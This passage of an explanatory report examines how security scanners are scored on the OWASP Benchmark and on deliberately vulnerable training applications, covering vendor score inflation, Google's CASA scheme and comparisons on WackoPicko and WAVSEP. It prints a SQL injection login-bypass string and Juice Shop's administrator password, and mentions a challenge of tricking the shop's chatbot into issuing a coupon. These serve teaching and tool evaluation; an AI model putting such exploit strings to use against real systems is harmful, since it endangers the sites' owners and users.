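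The statement calls the Benchmark "a beneficial tool worthy of further development". It also describes the project as early-stage and technically limited, and says the board was "not comfortable" with its original use to promote a vendor's tool. It does not say that anyone falsified a score, that Contrast cheated or that Wichers designed the test to favor Contrast. The board's concerns were about marketing and independence, since even a genuine score can be poor evidence for a vendor's claims.

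Contrast continued to advertise its Benchmark results after the demotion. In a December 2016 brief, eleven months after the statement, it still claimed that the results called readers' reliance on static and dynamic tools into question. The brief described results from the Benchmark project as independently validated and did not mention the board's decision.

A similar dispute arose in 2017 over the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most important web security risks. Wichers had led that project since 2007. A draft of the new edition added "insufficient attack protection" as a risk, and critics noted that Contrast sold software that detects and blocks attacks. In Contrast Security's *Adding "A7* (2017), Williams replied that the process was open to everyone, that more than 20 vendors were building such products, and that Contrast benefited far more from other items on the list. He added that critics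 had made similar accusations about Aspect over the previous edition.

OWASP's current brand rules prohibit licensees from using its name or logo in any way that implies that OWASP endorses a company or its products. Its current *Conflict of Interest* policy (2024) applies to everyone who takes part in its activities, including project leaders.

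## How vendors reached high and perfect scores

Like Contrast, other vendors have advertised perfect scores on the OWASP Benchmark. Datadog announced 100% for its interactive tool in May 2024, and Fluid Attacks claims that its static analyzer finds every flaw and flags none of the decoys. Kiuwan's *DIY Guide to the OWASP Benchmark* reports that in April 2020 the company's static analyzer found every flaw and flagged 16.7% of the decoys, for a score of 83. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring applications, claims that its interactive tool found 110% of the flaws. All these figures come from the vendors, and none appears to have been independently checked.

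Vendors have several ways to raise a score, and they differ in what the higher score tells a buyer:

| Practice | What the higher score means | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement prompted by the suite | the tool probably does better on other code too | Sonar taught its analyzer to track data through arrays and objects |
| Rules fitted to the suite's patterns | the tool does better on code with the same patterns | no vendor admits to it; ShiftLeft explained how and declined |
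| Special settings | customers get the same result only with the same settings | Kiuwan has an analysis model named after the Benchmark |
| Dropped cases | the score belongs to a different test, usually an easier one | Sonar set aside 372 cases |
| Selective reporting | the score may be right, but the comparison with rivals is unreliable | Kiuwan still shows rivals' results from 2017 |
| Recognition of the test | nothing about the tool's ability | none found |

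### Better analysis or a better fit

*Takeaways from building a SAST product*, published in 2019 by SonarSource (now Sonar), describes how the company used the Benchmark during development. SonarSource had decided in 2018 to compete seriously in security analysis, and was writing an engine to trace visitors' input through Java, C# and PHP programs. The developers began with SQL injection, then tried the engine on the Benchmark's 1,572 injection cases. It found 27% of the flaws and flagged 21% of the decoys, for a score of 6, which is barely better than guessing.

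The developers learned from the false alarms that the engine had to track values inside arrays, collections and objects. They also made it recognize more sources of visitor input, more dangerous calls, and the standard methods that make input harmless. Recall rose to 74%, but the false positive rate rose to 30%, so the score was 44. Ordinary programs use arrays, objects and these methods too, so the changes probably helped Sonar's customers.

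The progress of FindBugs with its security plug-in is harder to interpret. Secodis reports that its score rose from 11.65 with version 1.4.0 of the plug-in to 39.1 with version 1.4.6, and concludes that the developers tuned it to the Benchmark. OWASP presented the plug-in's progress as improvement, and either explanation would fit the rise. ShiftLeft lists the tool with the same score of 39, the difference between 97% recall and a 58% false positive rate. If ordinary safe code set off as many false alarms as the decoys, and 5% of the places in a program were flawed, about 8% of the tool's reports would be correct, compared with 5% for a tool that flagged everything.

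Fitting rules to the test would not take much work. All 290 of ShiftLeft's false alarms came from the three snippets described earlier, and the company says it could have written code to handle them and reached a false positive rate of zero. It had already found every flaw, so its score would have gone from 75 to 100. ShiftLeft decided this would be "intellectually dishonest", because it would never put such a heavy computation into its product.

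Kiuwan's false alarms have similar causes, including the list trick, and Kiuwan says that only a dynamic or interactive tool can get such cases right. Fluid Attacks' static analyzer gets them right, if the company's claim is correct, but the company does not explain how. The analyzer might track the contents of lists in general, or it might handle only the few operations that the Benchmark uses. A buyer can find out by changing the snippet, for instance by adding more names to the list and removing one from the middle. An analyzer that handles only the Benchmark's operations would probably get the changed snippet wrong.

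A scanner can at least reach perfect recall without rules written for the suite. Burato, Ferrara and Spoto tested Julia, a commercial static analyzer made by their employer, in *Security Analysis of the OWASP Benchmark with Julia* (2017). Julia uses logical formulas to trace everywhere a visitor's input could go, and counts a path as possible unless it can rule it out. It found all 1,415 flaws and flagged 116 decoys, for a Benchmark score of about 90. Julia, too, flagged decoys that use the list trick.

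Even so, Julia needs a list of the places where input enters a program and the calls where that input becomes dangerous. Burato and colleagues warn that the analysis can miss injection flaws if the list is incomplete, and that completing it is daunting because Java has so many frameworks. The Benchmark uses very few of them, so a vendor could list every entry point and dangerous call in the suite and still miss many in real applications.

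### Settings chosen for the test

Users have to select an analysis model called "OWASP-benchmark" before scanning the Benchmark with Kiuwan. Kiuwan's guide doesn't explain how this model differs from the default. Perhaps the model only switches on the eleven rules the guide lists, one for each category, but a customer would presumably use a different model for its own application.

Fluid Attacks publishes its whole configuration, which runs eleven checks on the test cases, five helper files and a settings file. Limiting the checks makes little difference to the score, because the scoring program ignores reports of the wrong type. The scoring program itself merits closer scrutiny from buyers, because Fluid Attacks uses a modified copy of OWASP's plug-in, which it says it needed to work with its latest scanner. The company has published the copy and asked OWASP to adopt the changes, so anyone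 can compare the two versions.

New Relic configured its product to also monitor calls it normally treats as low priority. Burato and colleagues ran four of Julia's 45 checkers and let Julia read the application's configuration files, which it normally doesn't read, for privacy reasons. Reading those files is easy to justify, since some of the hashing cases specify the algorithm only there.

OWASP asks vendors to disclose changes like these, and these companies did, at least in part. Datadog's announcement gives no settings or steps for repeating the test. Disclosed settings are fair if customers could use them in practice, which a buyer can check by scanning its own code with the vendor's Benchmark settings. If the scan takes all night or produces thousands of reports, the vendor earned its Benchmark score with a configuration that the buyer will never use.

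### How Sonar got from 44 to 84

When SonarSource's engine had 74% recall and a 30% false positive rate, the company's developers examined the remaining false alarms and decided that many of the test cases were wrong. They excluded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases. On the other 1,200, SonarSource reported 85% recall, a 1% false positive rate and a score of 84. It also published its own copy of the suite, rearranged to show which cases it had excluded.

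Some of the excluded cases put the vulnerable code in a branch that never runs, because the condition controlling it is always true or always false. Sonar argues that a vulnerable branch will eventually run in real life, and that a condition that never changes is an ordinary bug, for which it has other rules. This is a reasonable policy for a product, and Checkmarx takes much the same view of dead code, but it is a weak reason for leaving the cases out of a score. Sonar also wrote that its engine cannot determine which branches are reachable and probably never will. The exclusion therefore removes false alarms caused by a real limit of the tool, and a buyer who wants reports only of exploitable flaws would need to know about them.

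Sonar also excluded 78% of the path traversal cases, in which creating a Java `File` object from a visitor's input counts as a flaw. It argued that the danger arises only when the program reads or writes the file. That is correct for `File`, which only stores a path, but Sonar applied the same argument to `FileOutputStream`, where it is wrong. Creating a `FileOutputStream` opens the file and erases its contents unless the program opens it in append mode, so an attacker who can choose the file name can destroy a file before the program writes anything.

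The third group was the 126 trust boundary cases, which Sonar considered unexploitable. Sonar said that Dave Wichers, the Benchmark's main author, had proposed dropping them from a future version. However, the post's appendix places these cases outside the 1,572, so they cannot account for any of the 372.

The post doesn't specify how many of the 372 excluded cases were flaws or decoys, so the engine's score on the full set could fall within a wide range. ShiftLeft's table of the suite lists 819 flaws and 753 decoys in the six injection categories. In the worst case for Sonar, all 372 excluded cases were decoys and the engine flagged every one. It would then have flagged about 376 of the 753 decoys, or 50%, and with 85% recall its score would be 35. In the best case, all 372 were flaws and the engine found them all, which would raise its recall to 92% and its score to 91.

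Sonar's earlier results narrow the range. On all 1,572 cases, 74% recall means about 606 flaws found, and a 30% false positive rate means about 226 decoys flagged. Suppose that Sonar excluded 78% of the 133 path traversal flaws, which is 104, and that its engine had missed all of them. The other 268 excluded cases would be decoys. The figures then fit together almost exactly:

| Cases | Flaws found | Recall | Decoys flagged | False positive rate | Score |
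|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,572 | 606 of 819 | 74% | 226 of 753 | 30% | 44 |
| The 372 excluded (estimate) | 0 of 104 | 0% | 221 of 268 | 82% | −82 |
| The 1,200 kept (estimate) | 606 of 715 | 85% | 5 of 485 | 1% | 84 |

The exclusions alone could therefore explain the whole rise from 44 to 84. Sonar may have improved the engine between the two measurements, which would account for some of the rise, but 44 is the last result it gave for the full injection set. The 84 also covers only 1,200 of the Benchmark's 2,740 cases, because Sonar was testing an engine for injection flaws and left out the other five categories.

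Sonar used a different method for the results it published in 2023. Gigleux, a product manager, says in *Enhancing SAST Detection* that staff wrote their own answer key for each benchmark. If a benchmark counted a case as a flaw and they disagreed, they added it to the list of places where a tool should report nothing. This lowers rivals' scores more than leaving the case out would, because a tool that agrees with OWASP is marked as raising a false alarm. According to Tristant, Sonar excluded about 7% of the Benchmark cases. In 2019 it had set aside 24% of the injection cases, so Sonar's own results from the two years are not comparable.

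The new scores also include some human judgment. Some of Sonar's rules only mark code for a person to review. In *Sonar's Scoring on the Top 3 Java SAST Benchmarks*, Gigleux describes a file that lists which of the marked places are safe. This file takes the place of the customer's own review, so the score in effect measures the analyzer and a Sonar expert together. A fair comparison would give a rival's reports the same review. Sonar publishes the file and the answer keys and invites corrections, so others can at least see what it did.

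### Finding 110% of the flaws

Recall cannot be more than 100%, because a tool cannot find more of the listed flaws than the suite contains. New Relic's 110% score must therefore include something besides recall.

New Relic also reports 315% for weak hashing. The Benchmark has 129 weak hashing flaws, so 315% would be about 406 reports. The company explains that its tool watches both the application and the Java runtime, the software that runs it. In its example, Java used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, to check the signature on a library file. That use of SHA-1 may be worth knowing about, but it is not one of the 129 flaws in the answer key, and a tool could make 406 such reports and still miss some of those flaws.

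The surplus in hashing may even hide missed flaws elsewhere. New Relic doesn't say how it calculated the 110%, but if it averaged the eleven categories, their scores add up to 1,210. Subtracting hashing's 315 leaves 895 for the other ten, an average of about 90%. Pooling all the flaws instead gives nearly the same result. New Relic also claims a perfect score in catching real threats, but if it had found every flaw in the other ten categories, the overall average would have been about 120%.

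New Relic suggests that a result above 100% hints at an ability to find previously unidentified vulnerabilities. Repeated reports about Java's own signature check are not evidence of that ability, but they show why OWASP's scoring program counts each test case only once.

### Choosing which results to show

Kiuwan reran the Benchmark in August 2025 and again reported that it found every flaw, with a 16% false positive rate. The same page still shows a 2017 comparison of 17 tools, with the rivals' names removed. Kiuwan says the comparison is old but a good indicator because it regularly updates its own product, though its rivals presumably update theirs too. Fluid Attacks advertises a score almost three times the commercial average but doesn't say which products it averaged or when they were tested.

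Kiuwan's weighted version of the Benchmark score gives most injection flaws a weight of 10 and weak randomness a weight of 2. Kiuwan reports perfect recall in every category, so the weights can change only its false positive rate. It acknowledges that its false alarms are concentrated among the critical categories, so the weighting should lower its own score, although it could still widen the gap with rivals that miss injection flaws.

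ZAP avoids the problem by publishing a pass or fail for every test case. For command injection, one set of its results shows 224 passes out of 251, and another, from September 2026, shows 193. A company choosing which results to advertise would probably have shown only the higher score.

As with Juliet, there appears to be no documented case of a scanner that recognizes the Benchmark and gives prepared answers. Such a scanner would be easy to build, because the test files have names such as `BenchmarkTest00031` and the answers are public. Following a vendor's instructions for repeating a result would not expose it, but the renaming test described for Juliet would, as long as the buyer also changes the web addresses.

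### Whether the gains carry over to other code

The vendors' best defence is that a public test reveals real weaknesses, and that fixing them improves the product for everyone. Sonar's account partly supports this. Its developers learned from the Benchmark that their engine lost track of data in arrays, as it would have in a customer's program. But Sonar also wrote that good results on a benchmark don't necessarily mean that a tool can detect real vulnerabilities, and it had started to study CVEs and the fixes programmers make in open-source projects as well.

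Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the defence. Such a test would run two versions of an analyzer, from before and after its developers worked on the suite, on real programs that the developers had not used. If recall rose there too, the improvement would be general. The FindBugs plug-in would be a good subject because it is free and its Benchmark score more than tripled between two known versions.

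The available studies instead compare how the same tools do on artificial and real code. *PyFlow* (2026) introduces a static analyzer for Python and also tests several existing tools, using artificial programs written by a language model and 108 CVEs from 62 open-source projects. Every tool did substantially worse on the real flaws. Pattern-matching tools were still right in 73% to 82% of their reports, but they found only 12% to 27% of the flaws, and Pysa reported nothing. The artificial programs were recent, so the tools' makers had probably not tuned their products to them, and real code therefore seems to be harder even without such tuning.

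*A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024), by contrast, found no significant difference between the tools' results on artificial and real-world benchmarks. Most of the flaws in both kinds of benchmark were of types that a tool can recognize from how a program uses certain sensitive functions, so the complexity of the rest of the program mattered less.

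The two results are compatible, and they suggest that gains carry over to other code for some types of flaw but not for others. A tool that can detect outdated hash functions in the Benchmark should detect many of them in a customer's program, but a tool that can trace input through a few lines of a test page may still fail to do so in a large application. A vendor's results for hashing and cryptography are therefore better evidence of how its tool will perform on other code than its results for SQL injection, which most buyers care about more.

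### When a score becomes a condition of approval

The Benchmark became part of how some developers got access to users' data. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, apps requesting the most sensitive access to Google users' data must pass a security assessment every year. For this, Google uses the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), run by the App Defense Alliance, an industry group that includes Google. The Alliance's *CASA Tier 2 Process* describes a route in which developers scanned their own application and sent the results to an authorized assessor, who did not need to see the code.

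Developers could use scanners that the App Defense Alliance had configured for them or choose their own. The Alliance's *Scan Your App* lists conditions for choosing another tool, including that it must "Meet OWASP Benchmark standard". The Alliance's *Other Tools Testing Guidance* required developers to submit the tool's Benchmark scorecard and scanning settings, and the Alliance expected the tool to detect all the real vulnerabilities relevant to CASA.

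The guidance sets no limit on false alarms and no minimum Benchmark score, so a tool that flagged every test case would have met the stated expectation with a Benchmark score of zero. The guidance also lists "false negative" twice, the second time with the definition of a false positive.

A noisy tool would have caused trouble at the next step, though, because to pass, the scan of the developer's own application had to show no findings of the types that attackers were most likely to exploit. The most convenient tool for a hurried developer would have reported every flaw on the Benchmark and nothing on the developer's application. An assessor could have noticed different settings for the two scans, but not if the tool itself had recognized the Benchmark. There is no sign that anyone did this, but unlike ordinary buyers, developers under this scheme had a reason to want such a tool.

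The rule also favoured tools the Alliance had already accepted. In *Before you begin*, the App Defense Alliance asks for Benchmark results only from developers who used custom or alternative tools. Fluid Attacks' scanner was on the Alliance's list, and Chavarría advertised this on the company's blog in *Our AST tool's static scanning is CASA-approved to secure your cloud apps*.

Users of other tools could struggle to produce the scorecard. In 2023 a user of SonarQube, Sonar's analyzer, replied to the company's 2019 post because auditors wanted an official Benchmark result for CASA. OWASP's script for collecting SonarQube's findings picked up about 200 of roughly 18,000, which gave a score between 0 and 3. Repairing the script raised the score to about 46. That result still looked odd, with 100% recall and 100% false positives for SQL injection, possibly because the repaired script also counted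 code that SonarQube only marks for review. The scorecard thus depended heavily on a conversion script that neither Sonar nor OWASP was maintaining.

Such a rule can change a vendor's priorities. In 2019 Sonar had written that it would be "completely wrong" to score 100, but in the company's reply its representative said that the script had been broken for at least four years and that Sonar was "kind of forced to jump on it". Sonar published its new benchmark results soon afterwards. CASA was only part of the reason, since potential customers had also been asking why rival tools reported more.

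The Benchmark requirement has probably lapsed. The App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) added an option for a laboratory to do the Tier 2 assessment. In a notice with a deadline in October 2024, which a developer posted in the forum thread *Google CASA Tier 2 Certification*, Google offered only assessments by authorized laboratories. Nielsen, who develops the email program MailMate, reported in *MailMate passed the CASA tier 2 security assessment (hurrah?)* (2025) having completed the assessment for free the year before, but now having to pay a laboratory between $540 and $1,800.

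App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* now describes both of the scheme's levels as tested and verified by a laboratory. The Alliance has since become part of the Linux Foundation, whose *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) also describes validation by accredited outside laboratories. But the Alliance never took down the old instructions. Its page on custom tools still includes the Benchmark condition, and in October 2025 the menu beside its *CASA Authorized Assessors* still listed the self-scan route. None of these documents specifies whether the laboratories' own scanners must meet the Benchmark standard.

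Using a laboratory removes the developer's choice of scanner, but it may not change the tests much. One developer in the forum thread, who had passed under the old rules, said the laboratories were doing basically the same tests. Nielsen also objects that developers still decide which source code to send and can replace all of it the day after they pass.

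## WebGoat, Juice Shop and other deliberately vulnerable applications

A dynamic scanner on the OWASP Benchmark attacks 2,740 pages one at a time, and nothing it does on one page affects another. In a real web shop, the scanner first has to find the pages, some of which appear only after a script runs in the browser or a customer logs in. It must then stay logged in, fill a basket before it can test the checkout, and sometimes use one flaw to reach the next. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) point out in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* that a scanner is certain to miss a flaw it cannot reach, whereas one with a poor attack engine only might.

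Deliberately vulnerable applications can test all of these skills, but the best-known ones, WebGoat and Juice Shop, were designed mainly for teaching, which makes them awkward to use for grading.

### Lessons and challenges

WebGoat is a Java application made up of lessons. Each lesson explains a type of flaw, such as SQL injection, sets assignments in which learners must exploit a real vulnerability with the help of hints, and ends with ways to prevent the flaw. Some assignments also need WebWolf, a second application that acts as the attacker's computer and can host a file or receive email. OWASP describes teaching as WebGoat's primary goal and says the team hopes to turn it into a benchmarking platform. A learner who opens a lesson already knows which flaw it contains, so WebGoat mostly tests whether people can exploit a flaw rather than find one.

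Juice Shop is closer to a real application. It is an online shop with customer accounts, baskets, product reviews and a support chatbot. In the *Introduction* to the project's companion guide, Kimminich calls it a tool for awareness, training, demonstration and exercise. OWASP's *Challenge hunting* lists 113 challenges for version 20, each with hints and a full solution. They include placing an order that makes the customer rich and tricking the chatbot into issuing a coupon.

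Users track their progress on a score board, which they first have to find. It shows a rating of one to six stars for each challenge, and the developers have adjusted these ratings over the years in response to user feedback. A notice with confetti appears as soon as someone solves a challenge. According to OWASP's *Challenge tracking*, 33 challenges have a second part, in which the user identifies the vulnerable lines of code and then chooses the correct fix from three or four options.

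OWASP's *Vendor's guide* warns against using the score board to grade scanners, because solving a challenge is fundamentally different from finding the vulnerability behind it.

### Logging in as the administrator

One two-star challenge, Login Admin, asks the user to log in with the administrator's account. The shop's server puts whatever the visitor types as an email address straight into a database query, which in simplified form is:

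```sql
SELECT * FROM Users
WHERE email = '<email>' AND password = '<hash>' AND deletedAt IS NULL
```

If the visitor types `' or 1=1--` as the email address, the query becomes:

```sql
SELECT * FROM Users
WHERE email = '' or 1=1--' AND password = '<hash>' AND deletedAt IS NULL
```

As in the earlier attack on the customer page, the added condition matches every row. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, so the query no longer checks the password. The shop then logs the visitor in as the first user, who is the administrator.

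A scanner has to run the shop's scripts to reach the login form. It might then try a single quotation mark as the email address. The server returns an error message that can include the query text, which is enough for the scanner to report SQL injection. If the scanner also tries `' or 1=1--`, a very common test string, it solves the challenge by accident.

Two more challenges, Login Bender and Login Jim, involve the same flaw. To solve them, the attacker must log in as a particular customer, for example by entering that customer's email address followed by `'--`. OWASP thinks a dynamic scanner could realistically solve only Login Admin. The score board would therefore show one of the three challenges as solved, although the scanner had found the only flaw involved.

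A human tester who uses the SQL injection to log in as administrator can then open the shop's administration page, which solves another challenge, and delete all the five-star feedback there, which solves one more. But solving Login Admin doesn't prove that the tester found the injection. OWASP's *Challenge solutions* gives the administrator's password as `admin123`, and anyone who guesses it and knows the email address can solve the challenge by logging in normally.

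### Why marking is harder

The score board can be too strict, as in one cross-site scripting challenge that accepts only a specific attack string, although any script that ran would prove the flaw. It can also be too generous, since users earn ticks for reading the privacy policy or closing several notices at once. Tags identify some of the challenges that the developers consider unserious or contrived. To grade a scanner fairly, a buyer would have to list the flaws and their locations instead of the challenges, and then match the scanner's reports to that list by hand.

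Even that list would probably be incomplete, because an application of this size is likely to have flaws that nobody planted. Each Juliet test case targets one flaw, so graders can ignore reports of any others. In a whole application, any report might be correct, so someone has to check each reported flaw that is not on the list.

It is also unclear what counts as one flaw. Doupé and colleagues built WackoPicko, a photo-selling website with 16 listed vulnerabilities, to test scanners. Two of the 16 result from the same unchecked parameter. One lets an attacker run a script from another website, and the other lets an attacker read files on the server. Every page also has a search box at the top, and the search results are open to cross-site scripting. A scanner could report that flaw once, or once per page, though a single repair would fix it.

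False alarms are even harder to measure. Vulnerable applications usually have no full list of decoys, so the number of safe places is unknown and a false positive rate or a Youden index means little. Doupé and colleagues simply counted the false alarms. WebInspect, a commercial scanner, raised 215 with the simplest setup and 317 with a login, while no other scanner raised more than 26.

Two recurring errors explain WebInspect's large number of false positives. The scanner submitted file names as test input, found them again on pages such as the guestbook, and reported that the server was revealing where it stored its files. It also reported ordinary links such as `/users/home.php` as locations on the server's disk. An engineer who recognized these two patterns could quickly dismiss most of the reports.

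A buyer also has to record how the application was installed. Juice Shop disables its potentially dangerous challenges, and the flaws behind them, by default when it runs in Docker, a popular tool for running packaged software. A scanner that doesn't report those flaws in Docker should not lose marks for it.

### Eleven scanners on WackoPicko

Doupé and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, considered existing test applications. They thought WebGoat was designed more for education than for realistic tests, and that vendors might have optimized their scanners for other well-known sites. An old version of a real program would have lacked a complete list of its vulnerabilities.

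Researchers ran eight proprietary and three open-source scanners on WackoPicko, each in three ways. In the first, the scanner got only the address of the home page. In the second, it also got a username and password or a recorded login. In the third, the scanner first recorded a person visiting every vulnerable page, uploading a picture, buying another and using a coupon.

The best four scanners (Acunetix, Burp, N-Stalker and WebInspect) each found six of the 16 flaws across all three setups. The average scanner found 3 when given only the home page address and 4.5 across all three setups, so human guidance helped considerably but still left most of the flaws undiscovered. Price predicted results poorly. Burp cost about $190 and found as many flaws as WebInspect, which cost at least $6,000.

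Every scanner found the SQL injection in the login form. Only Burp found the command injection, whose output never appeared on the page. It used the same `ping` delay as on the OWASP Benchmark.

No scanner found the other eight flaws. One required the attacker to register an account under a malicious first name and then visit a page listing users with similar names. Another required uploading a picture, which the scanners failed to do. A third allowed customers to apply the same coupon repeatedly until their order was free. That flaw involves no strange input or error message, so a tester has to understand that a coupon should work only once.

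A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16 flaws. The one they missed was that the site did not check links to the high-quality pictures, so anyone with a picture's address could open it without paying. This is strong evidence that unusually obscure flaws were not the scanners' problem. But because the students worked as a group, the result does not show how many flaws a typical tester would find alone.

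Doupé and colleagues ranked the scanners by giving points for each flaw found, based on how hard it was to reach and detect, and acknowledged that these weights were subjective. They also used a comparison that needs no weights. Scanner A "strictly dominates" scanner B if it finds everything B finds with the same setup or a simpler one, and also finds another flaw or needs a simpler setup for at least one. A then ranks above B however a buyer weights the flaws. No scanner dominated Burp, because only Burp found the command injection. This method often leaves two scanners unranked, but a buyer can apply it to any suite before deciding which flaws matter most.

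Acunetix came first in the points ranking and advertised the result on its website. The page now says that "Invicti Web Vulnerability Scanner" came first, although no product of that name took part. A bulk replacement of the brand name probably caused the error.

### Scanners on one another's demonstration sites

The same year, security consultant Larry Suto ran scanners from seven vendors on all of the vulnerable websites that those vendors host for customers to try their products. He expected each scanner to do best on its own vendor's site, so he reasoned that whichever most often came second would be the best overall. SemiAccurate's *Web Security Scanners Evaluated* (2010) contains the first half of the study. Suto ran each scanner with its default settings, then ran all but Qualys again after showing them every page. Qualys was a managed service that customers could not train.

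NTOSpider found 94% of the flaws after training. Hailstorm came second with 62%, up from about 40% before training. Some scanners did badly even on their own vendors' sites, where WebInspect missed 42% of the flaws after training and Acunetix missed 31%. Suto considered this alarming, but it also suggests that those vendors hadn't tuned their products very thoroughly to their own sites.

Suto compiled the list of flaws by combining the scanners' reports and checking them by hand. Any flaw that every scanner missed was therefore left out, which raised every scanner's recall. On WackoPicko, the same method would have omitted the eight flaws that no scanner found, and the best products would have scored 75% instead of 38%.

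Six scanners took part in both studies, though mostly in different versions:

| Scanner | Flaws found on WackoPicko (of 16) | Flaws found on vendors' sites after training |
|---|---|---|
| Acunetix | 6 | 47% |
| Burp | 6 | 36% |
| WebInspect | 6 | 34% |
| AppScan | 5 | 55% |
| Hailstorm | 4 | 62% |
| NTOSpider | 3 | 94% |

The two tests rank the products in nearly opposite orders. This may be partly because NTOSpider had moved from version 3.2 to 5.0. The choice of sites also mattered. Suto wanted at least 100 flaws in total, and 42 of those he counted were on the site of NTOSpider's maker. Qualys missed 39 of the 42, many of them because it could not process enough JavaScript.

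Vendors disputed the results. CGISecurity's *Larry Suto Web Application Security Scanner Comparison Report Inaccurate Vendors Say* (2010) reprints extracts in which Acunetix complains that Suto gave its scanner no login details, and HP, which sold WebInspect, says that several of the listed vulnerabilities were false positives. Acunetix's complaint conflicts with Suto's description of his method, in which he says he supplied login details wherever a site used them and the scanner supported them.

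Suto had left out Netsparker, and its maker ran the test as soon as the report appeared. Invicti's *Netsparker Detects More Web Vulnerabilities Than Other Scanners in Larry Suto Report* (2010) reports that Netsparker beat the established products. The headline makes the result look like Suto's, but the company scored its own product after the list of flaws was public.

Suto avoided WebGoat. In the second half of the study, which SemiAccurate (2010) published a day later, he writes that some vendors knew customers tried scanners on such applications and had programmed their products to report the flaws already found there. He names no vendor and gives no example. Nobody appears to have documented a similar accusation about Juliet or the OWASP Benchmark.

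### The WAVSEP comparisons

The longest series of scanner comparisons used WAVSEP, a collection of vulnerable pages by the security consultant Shay Chen. *Web Application Scanner Benchmark (v1.0)* (Chen, 2010) compared 43 free and open-source scanners after nine months of work. Later editions added commercial products, and *WAVSEP Vulnerability Scanner Benchmark 2013/2014* (Chen, 2014) covered 63 scanners and online services. Chen measured crawling separately, and also compared prices, login support and the input formats each scanner could handle.

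WAVSEP is less like WackoPicko than like the OWASP Benchmark, since it consists of many small, similar test cases. It does have decoys, but very few of them. SecToolAddict's *WAVSEP 2017/2018* (2017), the sixth edition on Chen's blog, gives these numbers:

| Type of flaw | Flawed cases | Kinds of decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 816 | 8 |
| Making the server fetch an attacker's file or address | 216 | 6 |
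| SQL injection | 136 | 10 |
| Cross-site scripting | 66 | 7 |
| Redirecting visitors to any website | 30 | 9 |

The edition also had 224 new command injection cases, half of which sent their input as JSON or XML. Many scanners could not find the JSON and XML pages by themselves. For more than 250 JSON and XML cases, Chen's team had to show the scanners the structure of the requests or give them the results of another scanner's crawl. The published detection rates therefore don't reflect the scanners' failure to find these pages, which customers would have experienced.

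Invicti's *Web Vulnerability Scanners Comparison* uses the results to advertise Netsparker, since renamed Invicti, as the only scanner that found every vulnerability. It gives these averages over the categories in which each product had a result:

| Scanner | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Netsparker | 100% | 0% |
| WebInspect | 97.0% | 1.8% |
| AppSpider | 93.1% | 0% |
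| Burp | 86.2% | 4.9% |
| AppScan | 84.2% | 1.8% |

According to Chen's report, Netsparker scored 100% on command injection only after the testers switched off a feature that skips pages resembling ones already scanned. With the feature on, it scored 45.98%, or 103 of the 224 cases, which would have lowered its average to 91% and put it third. Invicti's page does not mention the setting.

There is a good argument for switching the feature off. Chen notes that WAVSEP's pages look very alike, which is rare in real applications, and that other products might need a similar adjustment. The 100% is probably the better measure of whether Netsparker can detect command injection, while the 46% mainly reflects a time-saving feature that doesn't suit this test. But customers would normally leave the feature on, so the advertisement should have disclosed the change.

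The other differences in the table are also less meaningful than they look. Burp's false positive rate, the highest of the five, comes from two kinds of decoy, one of the six in one category and one of the eight in another. AppScan found every flaw in three categories but only 11 of the 30 redirect flaws, and the average gives those 30 cases as much weight as the 816 for path traversal. Chen also warned that the redirect result did not reflect AppScan's latest version, but Invicti omits this warning.

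The suite had also aged. Arachni, an open-source scanner, lost points on cross-site scripting because its developers had removed tests for VBScript, a language that modern browsers no longer run. A standard installation of ZAP found about 75% of the SQL injections. ZAP matched its earlier, higher score only with experimental add-ons and more aggressive settings, which also seemed to produce many false alarms.

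### Where conventional scanners stand now

Academic researchers have kept using these targets. Khalil (2018), in *Why Johnny Still Can’t Pentest*, ran five open-source scanners on WackoPicko and WAVSEP. Amankwah, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical comparison of commercial and open‐source web vulnerability scanners*, tested eight scanners on WebGoat and Damn Vulnerable Web Application. They concluded that the commercial scanners were effective and that free ones such as ZAP and Skipfish could be too. They recommended that both kinds cover more of an application, detect more flaws and raise fewer false alarms.

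A more recent study, *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing*, still finds large gaps. It compares static and dynamic tools using OWASP's 2021 list of ten major web risks and the 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous CWEs. Dynamic tools alone were the better choice for four of the OWASP risks, static tools alone were better for three, and either kind worked for two. No tool found anything in the remaining risk category or in eight of the 25 CWEs. ZAP was the most effective dynamic tool. The study judged tools by the number and severity of the vulnerabilities they found, which can favour a tool that reports the same flaw at many addresses.

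Scanners have become better at navigating applications. ZAP's *OWASP Juice Shop* explains how the scanner can log in through a browser and recognize whether it is still logged in. ZAP's developers also check daily whether its crawler finds the Juice Shop pages that a person found by ordinary browsing. The published result is 91%.

That figure measures crawling rather than flaw detection, and about half of the expected addresses are images. ZAP missed `ftp/legal.md`, whose link leads a person to an open folder of confidential files and so to the solution of a one-star challenge. The list omits the address that handles logins, where the SQL injection is, so a crawler could score 100% without submitting the login form.

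OWASP says that automatic tools such as Arachni or Nikto might find some of Juice Shop's vulnerabilities but obviously will not complete its score board. The remark is about conventional scanners rather than agents built on language models.

### Grading people

Juice Shop works well for training beginners. Its tutorials guide them through some of the challenges, and a teacher can hide the harder ones until the class has finished the easier ones. It also supports capture-the-flag contests, where participants earn points by submitting a code for each challenge they solve. The companion guide has chapters for trainers and contest hosts, and one on detecting cheating.

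Cheating is easy because the answers are public. Besides the official solutions, OWASP's *Solutions* collects walkthroughs, recorded hacking sessions and scripts by other people. The official guide also prints the code of an automated test that solves one of the challenges. OWASP asks players not to read the application's source code because it would spoil every solution. Public answers don't harm a learner who uses them only when stuck, but an employer can't tell from a completed score board whether an applicant is a skilled tester or just followed instructions.

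Employers can learn more from the same application by watching the applicant work and asking how they recognized a flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how the developers should repair it. They can also repair a well-known flaw and plant a similar one somewhere else. Someone who has memorized the walkthrough will then report a flaw that is no longer there, so the employer can measure false alarms as well. Changing only the logo and product names would make little difference, since the published attacks would presumably still work.

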